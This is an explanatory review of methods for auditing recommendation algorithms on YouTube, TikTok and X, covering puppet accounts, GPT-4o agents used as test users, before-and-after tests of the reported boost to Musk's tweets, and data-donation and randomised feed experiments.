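Following the recommendations made little difference to how extreme the videos were. The average slant of right-wing videos moved from +0.77 to +0.79 for the very-right puppets, and the average slant of left-wing videos moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left puppets. The share of recommendations from channels on a list of "problematic" ones rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of the puppets encountered at least one such recommendation. Small shares can produce a figure that high because someone who follows 20 recommendations, each with a 2% chance of coming from a listed channel,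 has about a one-in-three chance of encountering at least one. The list was broad, with categories such as "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative" alongside "QAnon", so 2.5% is not the share of dangerous videos.

An earlier version of the audit, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), reported that recommendations led users to "increasingly radical content". It also cited a former YouTube employee's claim that the system promoted problematic content because it was engaging. The published version found no meaningful increase in extremity and based its concern on the problematic channels instead.

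Neither version compared the recommendations with what people would have watched without them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, made that comparison using the browsing records of a large US panel. They chose 125 viewing histories, most of them from people who watched a lot of far-right news, and gave each history to four logged-in bots. All four watched the person's first 60 videos. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one followed the top sidebar recommendation, one a random sidebar recommendation and one a random homepage recommendation.

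The researchers subtracted the partisanship of each recommended path from that of the person's own path. The difference would be negative if YouTube were pushing people towards the extremes, but it was positive under all three rules. The estimates were 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top of the sidebar and 0.016 for the rest of it, on a scale where one standard deviation across videos was 0.08. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels and small for centrists. In a second experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to moderate ones. After about 30 moderate videos, their sidebars looked like a centrist's, but their homepages still showed a few far-right videos after 90.

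Much of the disagreement between the two teams comes from their different baselines. Suppose a man would choose far-right videos 40% of the time, and 25% of his recommendations are far-right. His recommendations are strongly slanted compared with a new account's, but moderate compared with his own choices. Haroon and colleagues measured something close to the slant relative to a new account, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured the difference from the user's own choices.

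The man's choices are not entirely his own, though. If Chaslot's 70% figure is right, most of the videos in the panel's histories were recommendations. The experiment therefore compared using YouTube normally with letting it choose every video. It couldn't show what the same people would have watched without recommendations.

The methods also differed in other ways. Haroon's puppets were not logged in, because creating 100,000 Google accounts is difficult, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in trials that recommendations track a viewer's history differently for logged-out users. Choices like these may explain why auditors disagree about which political side YouTube favours. When Haroon's team trained puppets on an even mix of very-left and very-right videos, the homepages leaned heavily right. In the same year, *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (Ibrahim,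 AlDahoul and colleagues, 2023) reported a left lean in tests with simulated users of six political types.

Together, the audits support Chaslot on filter bubbles but give little support to the idea that YouTube pushes ordinary viewers towards extremism. But they tested a later system than the one he helped to build, and he may have been right about the earlier one. YouTube changed its recommendations substantially in 2019, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues know of no way to recreate the previous version.

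### Newer audits of TikTok and X

Yan and Wu extended the twin comparison to whole groups of accounts. For each video, they measured how much the comment lists of every two accounts differed and ranked the pairs from most alike to least alike. They then calculated

R = (average rank of pairs from different groups − average rank of pairs from the same group) ÷ (N(N − 1)/4)

where N is the number of accounts. R is near 0 if left and right accounts differ no more than accounts on the same side do, and 1 if every mixed pair differs more than every same-side pair.

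All the accounts saw nearly the same top ten comments, but sometimes in a different order, which a count of shared comments would have missed. On most of the 65 videos the order didn't depend on politics, but on more than a quarter of the 65, R for the order was above 0.25. The differences between groups were significant at the 1% level for 14 videos, when fewer than one would be expected by chance.

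It is much less certain that TikTok ranks comments higher when they suit the viewer's politics. Only five of the 14 videos had enough argument on both sides to test this, and all five came from the same channel. On some of them, right-leaning accounts saw right-leaning comments nearer the top, but the pattern for left-leaning accounts was inconsistent.

The larger TikTok audit by Ibrahim and colleagues covered the main feed during the 2024 US election campaign. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. Most of the opposing content shown to the Democratic accounts attacked Democrats. Likes, views, comments and follower counts did not explain the gap, so a simple preference for popular videos is an unlikely cause.

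A rule favouring Republicans is only one of the remaining explanations. Eight of the 12 Democratic source accounts used in training belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators. TikTok may have learned that one group liked politicians and the other liked influencers. The researchers mention this possibility and say they can't identify the mechanism from their data.

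*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, used 120 accounts on X during the same election. Thirty followed left-leaning media and politicians, 30 followed right-leaning ones, 30 followed a balanced set and 30 followed nobody. The last group shows what X offers new users before it has any political choices to work from. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), by Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, summarises the study as finding that right-leaning authors gained the most exposure to people who did not follow them.

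That finding doesn't prove that X promotes posts because they are right-wing, since a system that promotes agitating posts and posts that Elon Musk engages with could also favour the right. Efstratiou and colleagues found a similar advantage in real users' feeds from February 2023, but it disappeared once they allowed for authors' verification status, how agitating their posts were and whether Musk had replied to or reposted them.

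### AI agents as test users

Most test accounts follow a script. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues instead used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to decide what each account did. They wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, race, education, home city and political type, and ran 80 accounts on X for each persona, 1,120 in all. For 24 days starting on election day in 2024, the model read each post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each account split its time evenly between the "For You" feed, which X ranks, and the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

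| Type of post | Share of "Following" feed | Relative change in "For You" feed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +9.1% to +19.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% |

The changes are relative, so toxic posts went from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. The intervals are wide for a study with over 200,000 recorded posts because the researchers calculated them by resampling the 14 personas. Resampling personas was the right choice because accounts with the same persona behave alike.

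The averages combine users with very different results. "For You" raised the share of toxic posts by 80.3% for left-leaning accounts and made no clear difference for right-leaning ones. "For You" also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison measures the whole effect of switching feeds, not just the ranking.

The study's main advance is that it separates who a user appears to be from how the user behaves. In a scripted audit, a puppet posing as a 60-year-old usually also follows and watches what the researchers think a 60-year-old would. Here, for each persona, 20 accounts kept the original profile, while three other groups of 20 had a different birth date, a name suggesting a different gender or a network address in a different place. The persona given to GPT-4o stayed the same, so any average difference between the groups had to come from X's response to the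 profile.

Averaged over all personas, no such effect remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Of the 252 estimates for individual personas, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice the 13 expected by chance, and joint tests also pointed to real effects. X therefore probably responds to these details, but in different directions for different kinds of user. With only 20 accounts in each group, the study can't reliably show which users get which treatment.

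### Do puppets behave like people?

The usual objection to all these studies is that no real person behaves like a puppet account. Recommendation systems learn from behaviour, so unusual behaviour may produce an unusual feed. Haroon's puppets accepted every recommendation, while a human viewer would skip some. The X accounts in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* followed only political and media accounts. The TikTok accounts that Ibrahim and colleagues ran were at most a week old, so they provide little evidence about what long-term users see.

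Some of this behaviour may be more normal than it looks. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) used 20 Twitter accounts that never posted, liked or replied. It cites earlier research in which the less active three-quarters of users posted a median of zero times a month. By that standard, the AI agents on X may have been too active, because their instructions encouraged them to engage with at least one post in every five.

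Researchers can also copy real behaviour, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did with viewing histories. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) used fieldwork instead. Parents in Kyrgyzstan believed that YouTube was steering their children from Kyrgyz towards Russian. The team watched how children there found videos, then designed puppets that searched and browsed in the same ways. Assistants labelled the languages in 10,741 videos. Most of the recommendations were not in Kyrgyz, and accounts that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons tended to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than new accounts did. If far more children's videos exist in Russian, that could explain the first result, but it can't easily explain the second, because both groups of accounts drew on the same supply of videos.

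Morosini and colleagues argue that their agents need only be consistent, and realistic enough to trigger personalisation. If GPT-4o likes too many angry posts, it does so whether the profile gives an age of 25 or 55, and the bias cancels out when they compare the two. This works as long as the bias adds the same amount on both sides, but the individual figures in the table can still be biased. If GPT-4o, playing a progressive, opens the replies to hostile posts more often than real progressives do, X will show it more hostile posts, and the 80.3% will be too high for human users.

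How realistic a test account needs to be therefore depends on the claim. A single puppet can disprove a "never" claim, however strangely it behaves, but an estimate of how much toxic content the average user sees is only as good as the imitation of that user. In either case, a null result is weak evidence unless the researchers have checked, as Yan and Wu did, that the platform responded to the training. A null result may also occur because the platform recognised the accounts as fake. TikTok stepped up its bot detection after 11 November 2024, which ended the data collection by Ibrahim and colleagues.

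Test accounts cannot show how a feed affects the person watching it. Chaslot told the committee that people in filter bubbles become "very disinformed", and testing that requires human subjects. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports such experiments with YouTube recommendations and, as its title indicates, found little short-term effect on polarization. Detecting effects that build up over years would require a much longer experiment.

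## Public data before and after a reported change

Insiders usually describe a change only after it has happened, when it is too late to run test accounts on the old system. But posts stay online with their counts of likes, reposts and sometimes views, so researchers can collect those later. If an insider gives a date for the change, researchers can check whether the counts differ between posts from before and after it.

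Many other things happen around any given date, including other changes to the ranking, such as Meta's emergency changes in 2020. The test therefore needs a control, such as an account or topic that news and outages would affect equally but the reported change would not. Researchers subtract the control's change from the change in the posts in question, a method called difference-in-differences:

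effect = (affected posts after − affected posts before) − (control after − control before)

When one series is much larger than the other, percentage growth is a better comparison than absolute growth. For example, *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) reports that retweets of a set of contentious accounts rose by 70% after Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in October 2022, while retweets of a comparison group rose by 28%. Dividing 1.70 by 1.28 gives 1.33, so the contentious accounts gained about 33% beyond the general rise. That figure assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the purchase. Researchers can check whether the groups grew at the same rate before it, but not whether they would have continued to.

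A control can also provide evidence against a claim. On 22 January 2026 TikTok's US business moved to a new joint venture, and users soon alleged that it was censoring posts. In *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, Guinaudeau, Rutherford and colleagues counted posts containing particular keywords before and after that date. Posts with political keywords fell dramatically, but so did posts with non-political keywords, which political censorship should not have affected. TikTok's own explanation, a broad outage on 25 January, fits that pattern better. The test could detect only large effects, and the researchers warned that TikTok might have removed or hidden small numbers of posts without visibly affecting the overall trends (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). They also couldn't check reports that TikTok blocked the word "Epstein" in private messages, which outsiders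 can't access.

### The night after the Super Bowl

On 12 February 2023, Musk and President Joe Biden both tweeted their support for the Philadelphia Eagles in the Super Bowl. Biden's tweet got nearly 29 million impressions (views), while Musk's got 9.1 million before he deleted it. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which cites people familiar with the events and internal documents, reports that roughly 80 people then worked on the problem, many of them through the night. By Monday afternoon, 13 February, Twitter had deployed code that boosted Musk's tweets "by a factor of 1,000" and let them bypass the usual filters and the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed. When the article appeared, the boost was still in place, but at a factor below 1,000.

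The claim that Musk's posts were boosted on 13 February is easier to test than most insider claims because it specifies a day, a direction and a single account. If it is true, his view counts should have jumped that day and other people's should not have.

Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee who had been on paid leave for months (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'*). Platformer's journalists stood by their reporting. Musk said that a review of his likes and views over six months, "especially as a ratio of followers", disproved the claim, but he admitted that a bug had briefly made replies as prominent as ordinary tweets. On 12 February he had also said that an overloaded service had kept up to 95% of his tweets from being delivered. His views could therefore have risen because of a deliberate boost, the reply bug, the repair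 of the overloaded service or more interesting tweets that week.

Timothy Graham, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, downloaded the view counts through Twitter's API, which lets outside software request data. *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* (Nickels, 2023) reports that Musk's impressions rose by 737% in the hours of the reported change and that his daily total nearly tripled. *Did Elon Musk hack Twitter's algorithm to become the most followed user?* (gHacks) quotes Graham's conclusion that the allegations were "fully supported by the data". The data support the date and direction of the reported change, but they can't show that Musk ordered it or what the engineers did.

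The size of the jump depends on the baseline. A Washington Post analysis, carried in the Anchorage Daily News' *Elon Musk reinvents Twitter for the benefit of a power user* (2023), found that Musk's tweets got about 400 million views a day after the change. That was 2.9 times the typical daily figure of 137 million between 1 January and the Super Bowl, but only 1.7 times December's 231 million. Repairing the delivery fault could explain a return to December's level, but would not easily explain the further rise unless the fault had already existed in December.

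Musk's six-month review is a weak rebuttal. He had 127 million followers in January and about 129 million in mid-February, so dividing by follower count hardly changes the comparison. An average over six months can also hide a four-day peak. Outsiders couldn't repeat the review because Twitter only began displaying view counts in late 2022.

### Were the tweets just more appealing?

Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024), in *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*, compared Musk's tweets with Biden's. They used the first week of February as the baseline and expressed each tweet's views as a z-score:

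z = (views of the tweet − average views in the baseline week) ÷ standard deviation in that week

From 13 to 16 February, the running average of Musk's z-scores rose as high as 4, or four standard deviations above normal. Biden's showed no such rise, apart from a few individual tweets. A general surge in traffic, or a change in how Twitter counted views, should have raised both. Musk wasn't posting more, either. The researchers counted 194 tweets for 5–12 February and 80 for 13–16 February, or about 24 a day before the change and 20 a day after it.

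They then divided each tweet's likes by its views to estimate the chance that a viewer would like it, and found no systematic change. Suppose a typical tweet of Musk's used to get 10 million views and 100,000 likes, or 1%. If the system simply showed his tweets to four times as many similar people, a typical one would get 40 million views and 400,000 likes, which is still 1%. But if a system that predicts engagement promoted his tweets because people enjoyed them more, the share of viewers who like them should rise too, perhaps to 2%.

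Gravino and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say that this rules out the possibility that Musk's tweets were just more engaging. A boost also reaches people who care less about Musk and are less likely to press "like", so better tweets shown to a less interested audience could leave the share unchanged. But the two effects would have had to cancel out during the same four days for likes, retweets, replies and quotes. A change in how widely Twitter showed the tweets is a much simpler explanation.

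The flat like rate does not help distinguish a deliberate boost from a bug, since either could spread the same tweets more widely. The comparison with Biden does not help either. Musk posted 419 replies between 1 and 21 February and Biden posted 12, so a bug that made everyone's replies more prominent would have helped Musk far more than Biden. A better control would have been another famous person who replies often.

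Musk's stand-alone tweets offer another check, because the reply bug should not have raised their views. On 14 February he posted a meme in which a woman labelled "Elon's tweets" force-feeds milk to a woman labelled "Twitter". It got 118.4 million impressions, according to Platformer, whereas some of his tweets earlier that month had fewer than 8 million. But the meme was about the controversy, and one popular tweet is not enough evidence to settle the question. Comparing all his stand-alone tweets with all his replies would be far more informative.

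Views from Monday are also better evidence than views from later in the week, because Platformer's article on Tuesday gave many people a reason to look up Musk's account. By Wednesday, #BlockElon was the top trending hashtag. Gravino and colleagues found that Google searches about Musk rose about 50 standard deviations above the expected level for a few minutes on the night of 13 February, before the article appeared. They suggest that people were searching for him because he had suddenly filled their Twitter feeds. That is plausible, since interest in a news story doesn't usually vanish within minutes, but search data can't show what the searchers had just seen.

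All the view counts came from the company whose owner was disputing the story, and Platformer itself noted good reasons to doubt their accuracy. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did not use those counts in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. From 11 to 27 February, they recorded the first ten tweets in the ranked feeds of 806 US users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts those users followed. Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones, a difference of 1,236. The next largest difference for any account was 144. This confirms that the ranking system favoured Musk far more than anyone else. But only two days of the study came before the reported change, and the published totals cover the whole period, so they can't show when his advantage began.

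The public evidence therefore supports the claim that Twitter suddenly began showing Musk's tweets more widely on the date Platformer gave. The evidence that someone did this on purpose still comes mainly from the staff and documents Platformer cited.

### A thousandfold score and eightfold views

A rise of 737% means that views reached about 8.4 times their earlier level. A boost of 1,000 could still produce this much smaller rise, because the boost applied to the score. A feed uses scores only to put posts in order, so raising a score that is already the highest has no further effect.

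Suppose eight people open the app. Musk's tweet already comes first in one person's feed. To come first in the other seven, its score would have to be multiplied by 2, 4, 8, 15, 30, 60 and 90 respectively. If only the top post gets seen, these are the results:

| Factor applied to the score | People who see the tweet |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 8 |

Views can't grow more than eightfold in this example, because nobody else has opened the app. Real feeds show many posts and people open them several times a day, but the number of users and the time they spend still limit how much views can grow.

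The example also shows why the rise in views can't confirm the factor. Factors of 100 and 1,000 produce identical feeds, a case of observational equivalence, and other mechanisms might produce the same feeds too. Platformer described the boost both as a factor and as "a constant score", but a factor preserves the order among Musk's own tweets, while a constant gives them all the same score. Letting his tweets skip the filters, or removing the limit on how many could appear in one feed, would also have raised his views, and Platformer reported both changes. A large rise in views doesn't require a large factor either, since posts that reach more people also get more reposts. Only the code running that day could confirm the number, and the code Twitter released in March 2023 came too late to do so.

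### July 2024: a break without an insider

On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump, and shortly afterwards Musk endorsed Trump on X. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) examined engagement with Musk's account and other prominent political accounts from 1 January to 25 October and found that it had risen sharply since July.

| Measure | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
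|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | +52% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | +34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | +24% |

The last column divides Musk's growth by that of the others, for example 2.38 ÷ 1.57 = 1.52 for views.

Graham and Andrejevic had no insider's date to test, so they looked for a break in the engagement data. Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, explains that they used CUSUM (cumulative sum). This method adds up each observation's difference from the average. The total falls while engagement is below average and rises while it is above, so its lowest point marks the start of a lasting rise. They placed the break at about 13 July.

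A search like this will pick out a most likely date even in a series that rises gradually, and in an election year there is often a political event around that date that could seem to explain the break. If an insider had named 13 July before anyone looked at the data, a break on that day would have been much stronger evidence. Even then, the date alone couldn't show which of two events on the same day caused the break. Public attention to Trump and his supporters jumped after the shooting. *Sympathy over Polarization* (2025), an analysis of social media posts from the period, found that the assassination attempt became the overwhelmingly dominant topic.

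The other political accounts should capture some of that attention, and their views did rise by 57%. But Musk had just endorsed Trump, and he then gave more than $100 million to a group campaigning for Trump. Interest in Musk could easily have grown more than interest in Bernie Sanders, even without a change to the ranking system. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* points out that the original report never mentioned the assassination attempt, although Graham did later when he described the results.

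The like rate was useful for February 2023 but is ambiguous here. The figures imply that likes per view rose by about 20% for Musk and 46% for the other accounts. Viewers seem to have become more enthusiastic about political posts in general, which fits a surge of public interest. Musk's smaller rise could mean that X was showing his posts to people who cared less about them, or that curious people were reading his posts without pressing "like".

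Graham and Andrejevic also estimated that Musk's posts gained about 6.4 million views each beyond the increase for other accounts. Subtracting one increase from the other exaggerates the effect for an account as large as Musk's. The published figures imply that his posts averaged roughly 4.8 million views before the break, against 0.3 million for the others. If both had grown by the same 57%, Musk would have gained about 2.5 million more views per post than the others without any favouritism, which leaves around 3.9 million to explain.

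In a second comparison, five Republican-leaning accounts gained about 952,300 more views than five Democratic-leaning ones, but retweets did not differ significantly. Pixel Envy notes that the Democratic accounts all belonged to politicians, while the Republican ones belonged to commentators and Donald Trump Jr. Commentators may gain more views than legislators when political news breaks.

Graham and Andrejevic acknowledge that without access to X's systems, they can't know whether the company changed its ranking. Google searches for Musk over the same months would have given them a rough measure of public interest that X doesn't control. If views of his posts had risen much faster than the searches, the case for a boost would be stronger.

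A comparison around a fixed date still needs a good control. The Independent's *How Laura Loomer and other far-right users saw their X engagements plummet* describes a New York Times analysis of three users who criticised Musk's views on visas in December 2024 and then lost much of their reach. The quarrel fixes the date, but their reach may have fallen because many of their followers sided with Musk and muted them. Suitable controls would be similar users who quarrelled with someone else their followers admired.

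### Who controls the counts

Corsi (2023) explains in *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* that view counts suit these tests better than likes because a view requires no decision by the user. Twitter added view counts to its API only in January 2023, when no other platform offered them through an API. If the boost had come two months earlier, Graham could not have measured it this way.

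He nearly missed the chance, because Twitter had already announced that it would end free API access and charge at least $100 a month. HuffPost reports that Twitter briefly locked his account and removed the graphs soon after he posted them, then restored them. Gravino and colleagues say that the new access rules make studies like theirs harder to repeat.

By 2024, Graham and Andrejevic could no longer be sure that they had collected every post. Posts missing at random would do little harm. But if their tools missed more of the posts with few views after July than before, average views would appear to rise even if nothing had changed. Researchers who expect to test a claim can reduce that risk by saving counts from the relevant accounts and control accounts at regular intervals, starting before anyone reports a change.

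## What real users' feeds show

To learn what a ranking system shows real people, researchers have to ask them for their feeds, because view counts combine everyone's feeds and test accounts record feeds that no person reads. Researchers call this data donation. On some platforms, users can download a file of their account history and share it. The file may cover months of use, including on phones, but the platform decides what it contains, and a list of videos watched or posts liked leaves out anything the user was shown but ignored. Users can also install a browser extension, a small program that copies the posts on the page. It records the feed itself, in order, but usually only on desktop computers and only for people willing to install it.

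### Two feeds for the same person

If 25% of the posts in a man's feed are angry, the ranking system may have favored them, or he may follow angry people. To separate these effects, researchers also collect his chronological feed, which contains the newest posts from the accounts he follows. If 20% of those posts are angry, ranking has added 5 percentage points, and the other 20 come from his choice of whom to follow.

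Milli and colleagues made this comparison with the same recordings that revealed Musk's advantage in February 2023. Their extension hid each participant's homepage behind an overlay while it copied the top tweets. At the same moment, they fetched the participant's chronological feed through Twitter's API. Participants then answered questions about ten tweets from each feed, mixed together in random order.

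The tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, participants felt somewhat worse about the other side (0.17). Readers can misjudge an author's tone, so the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets and got similar results.

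The survey also tested the common defence that engagement ranking gives people what they want. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall (0.06 standard deviations) but the ranked political tweets lower (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. An insider's claim that users prefer the ranked feed can therefore match how they behave without matching what they say they want.

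When the researchers re-sorted each person's 20 or so tweets by those answers, the top ten contained less anger and hostility. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from fewer attacks on the reader's own side.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. Of the participants, 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% in the survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. These averages could therefore be larger or smaller for Twitter as a whole.

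The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, much as the viewing histories in the YouTube experiment were. A user may follow a commentator only because the ranked feed kept showing him to her. People who post may have learned that anger gets them seen, so angrier posts appear in both feeds. In either case, comparing the two feeds understates the effect ranking has had over the years.

### Seven weeks on one feed or the other

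In 2023 X let users choose between its ranked "For You" tab and its chronological "Following" tab. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used that choice to run a randomised experiment without the company's help, by paying people to stay on one tab.

The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, 6,043 of them completed a first survey, during which each person was randomly assigned one of the two feeds. They were offered $2.50 to keep to that feed and complete a second survey. About seven weeks later 4,965 did the second survey, and 85% said they had kept to their feed always or most of the time. The researchers could check this directly only for people who ran their Chrome extension, and found that 89% of them were on their assigned feed.

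The extension captured the first 100 posts in both feeds, whichever one the person was using. It was optional, and 784 participants ran it at the start and 599 at the end. A language model, Llama 3, classified the posts by political leaning and type of author.

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
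| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

After adjustment for differences between users, conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, a relative increase of about 20%. Liberal posts were 1.0 point more common, an increase of about 3%. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one, which is unsurprising in a sample with 46% Democrats and 21% Republicans. These results support a claim that ranking raised the conservative share, but not a claim that X showed these users mostly conservative posts. The conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% in Democrats' chronological feeds to 9.3% in their ranked feeds, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and Independents.

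The largest change was in posts from news organisations, which were 58% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The drop was about the same for liberal and conservative outlets. It could reflect a penalty on journalism, but it could also result from how often news organisations post. They post throughout the day, so they take up much of a chronological feed. A rule that holds back repeated posts by the same author, like the one X describes in its published notes, would make their posts less common even if it didn't single out news. Comparing news outlets with other accounts that post equally often would help to separate the two explanations.

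The extension collected both feeds from the same person at about the same time, so these results don't depend on the random assignment. They come only from the minority who agreed to run the extension on a desktop computer, whose feeds may differ from those of people who use X only on their phones.

### Switching on and switching off

The random assignment matters for measuring how the feeds affected people's opinions. Before the experiment, 1,206 participants had used the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one. Gauthier and colleagues compared those who had to switch with those who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

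| Outcome | Effect of switching ranking on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Calls the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

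All four effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. The individual estimates are rough. For example, the 95% interval for the Zelensky figure runs from 1.8 to 13.0 points. A more reliable index, which combines all the questions on policy and current events, moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Democrats' views hardly changed, so most of the movement seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

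Party loyalty and dislike of the other party did not change. This is compatible with what Milli and colleagues found, because they asked how people felt immediately after reading a tweet, and irritation at a tweet need not last seven weeks.

The group that had ranking switched off was three times as large as the other, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of an effect. Meta's 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram also found no change in political attitudes after replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one. If ranking's effect on opinions lasts after the ranking is switched off, switching it off after years of use won't reveal that effect. Many people nonetheless took Meta's result as evidence that ranking doesn't affect opinions.

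Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because of whom people follow. In the group that switched ranking on, 11.7% followed a conservative account by the end, against 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among the few who ran the extension at the end, conservative accounts' share of posts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for those who had switched ranking on. Someone who turned ranking off at that point would still see those posts.

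Graham writes in a commentary on the experiment that the new following patterns "endured even after switching back to the chronological feed". But nobody in the experiment switched ranking on and then off again. The evidence comes from long-time users of the ranked feed, who kept following much the same accounts after they left it. A third stage, in which the people who had switched ranking on went back to the chronological feed, would have tested the explanation directly.

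Differences between participants could also explain the results, because the researchers assigned only the second feed at random and participants had chosen the first themselves. Those who had picked the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Reweighting the sample to even out such differences left the results intact, but it can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as a wish to be in control. People with that trait might also react more strongly to a feed they hadn't chosen.

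The experiment also doesn't show which posts changed people's minds. Participants who switched ranking on got more conservative posts, but they also got far less news and more entertainment, and any of these changes might have mattered. A different kind of extension can test the effect of one type of post. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment that altered the feeds of 1,256 US users of X, again without the company's cooperation. The researchers moved posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes up or down the feed. Reducing exposure to these posts shifted feelings towards political opponents by more than two points on a 100-point scale, according to Graham. This is good evidence about that type of post, but the experiment tested the researchers' ranking, not X's.

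### Could it have been deliberate?

Neither the feeds nor the surveys can show that Musk wanted the conservative tilt. Posts in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, against 2,781 in the chronological one, so the system clearly favoured popular posts. If conservative posts drew more engagement in 2023, a formula that took no account of politics would have promoted them, but a hidden bonus for conservative authors could have produced the same results.

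Graham notes that a 2022 study from before Musk bought Twitter found that the platform amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. The tilt can therefore be explained without Musk, although he could have increased it. Gauthier and colleagues finished collecting data ten months before Musk endorsed Trump, so their results don't show what X did during the 2024 campaign.

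To detect a political bonus from outside, researchers would have to compare conservative and liberal posts that X's ranking system predicted would be equally engaging, but those predictions are internal to X. The closest substitute so far is the set of adjustments that made the right's advantage disappear in Efstratiou and colleagues' data.

### Angry replies

The weight on replies is a possible mechanism that involves no political intention. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) draws on feeds collected through a browser extension from 715 US users in September and October 2024. The participants also filled in a survey on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal freedom, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed.

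The researchers looked only at posts from accounts a person followed and checked which of them reached the "For You" feed. This accounts for which posts were available, so if someone follows mostly gardeners, seeing many gardeners' posts in the feed isn't mistaken for a sign that the system favors them.

They then compared each person's ranking of the values with the values in the posts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders match exactly, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. For everything that the followed accounts posted, the average correlation was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. For the values that X's ranking promoted, it was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a second study by the same team, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

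To explain the gap, the researchers recorded what participants did on X over the next 24 hours. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and those that Democrats replied to slightly contradicted their values on average (−0.07). Replies were only 6.8% of these interactions, but a ranking system can weight them much more heavily than likes. The researchers use a ratio of 27 to 1, taken from Twitter's 2023 code. At that ratio, a 2% chance of a reply adds as much to a post's score as a 54% chance of a like. So when a Democrat argues with a post, the system may predict that she will reply to similar posts and show her more of them.

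That story is plausible, but the evidence for the last step is thin. The study covered 961 interactions from 149 people. If 6.8% of those interactions were replies, the finding about replies rests on about 65 of them. The negative correlation can also be explained more simply, without a personal loop. On average across the whole sample, the promoted values leaned towards tradition, security and obeying rules, and away from caring for others. If X promoted such posts to everyone, people who put caring first would get a poor match even if they never replied to anything. Epstein and colleagues say the loop still needs a causal test.

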